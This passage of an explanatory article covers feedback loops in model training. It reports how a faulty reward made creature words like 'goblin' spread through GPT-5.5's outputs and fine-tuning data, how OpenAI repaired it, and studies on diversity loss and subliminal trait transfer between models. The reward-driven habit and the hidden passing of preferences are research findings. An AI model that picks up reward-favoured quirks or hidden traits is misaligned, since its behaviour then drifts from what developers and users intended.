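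The habit then spread beyond the nerdy personality, as mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contained the creatures, the model produced more such answers, and some of these became fine-tuning data that reinforced the habit. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

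This is almost the reverse of a vanishing tail, since a rare word became common. The goblins multiplied because a reward favoured them. The reuse of output is less well established as a cause, because OpenAI does not separate the goblins that came from reused answers from those that reinforcement learning spread directly. Reuse alone may not make a habit grow. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roe and colleagues in which the traits of models fine-tuned repeatedly on their own output mostly stayed stable.

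### Repairing the gaps that someone has noticed

Developers can often repair a problem once they know about it. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so its coding tool needed an explicit instruction to avoid goblins. Users can sometimes recover variety without retraining. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

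Finding a problem can depend on luck. OpenAI included the word "goblin" in its checks only because a safety researcher had come across a few examples and asked for it. Testing for an expected trait can also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used numbers to pass colour preferences from teacher models to students, and found that a student's preference for a similar colour could increase more than its preference for the teacher's own.

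KITE can only repair skills on its list, which has 20 entries for competition mathematics. When Luo and colleagues applied it to Wikipedia text, they had no such list and left out the diagnosis step. Perplexity still stayed stable over five rounds with KITE, while it rose steadily with ordinary high-temperature sampling. However, average perplexity could not show which topics the model had lost.

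A developer could look for unknown gaps by grouping held-out real text by rarity and comparing the old and new models' loss on each group. This requires no list of skills, but the sample must be very large because a small one would miss most of the rarest subjects.

For variety, the developer would also need recent answers from people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through a crowdsourcing service but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the answers.
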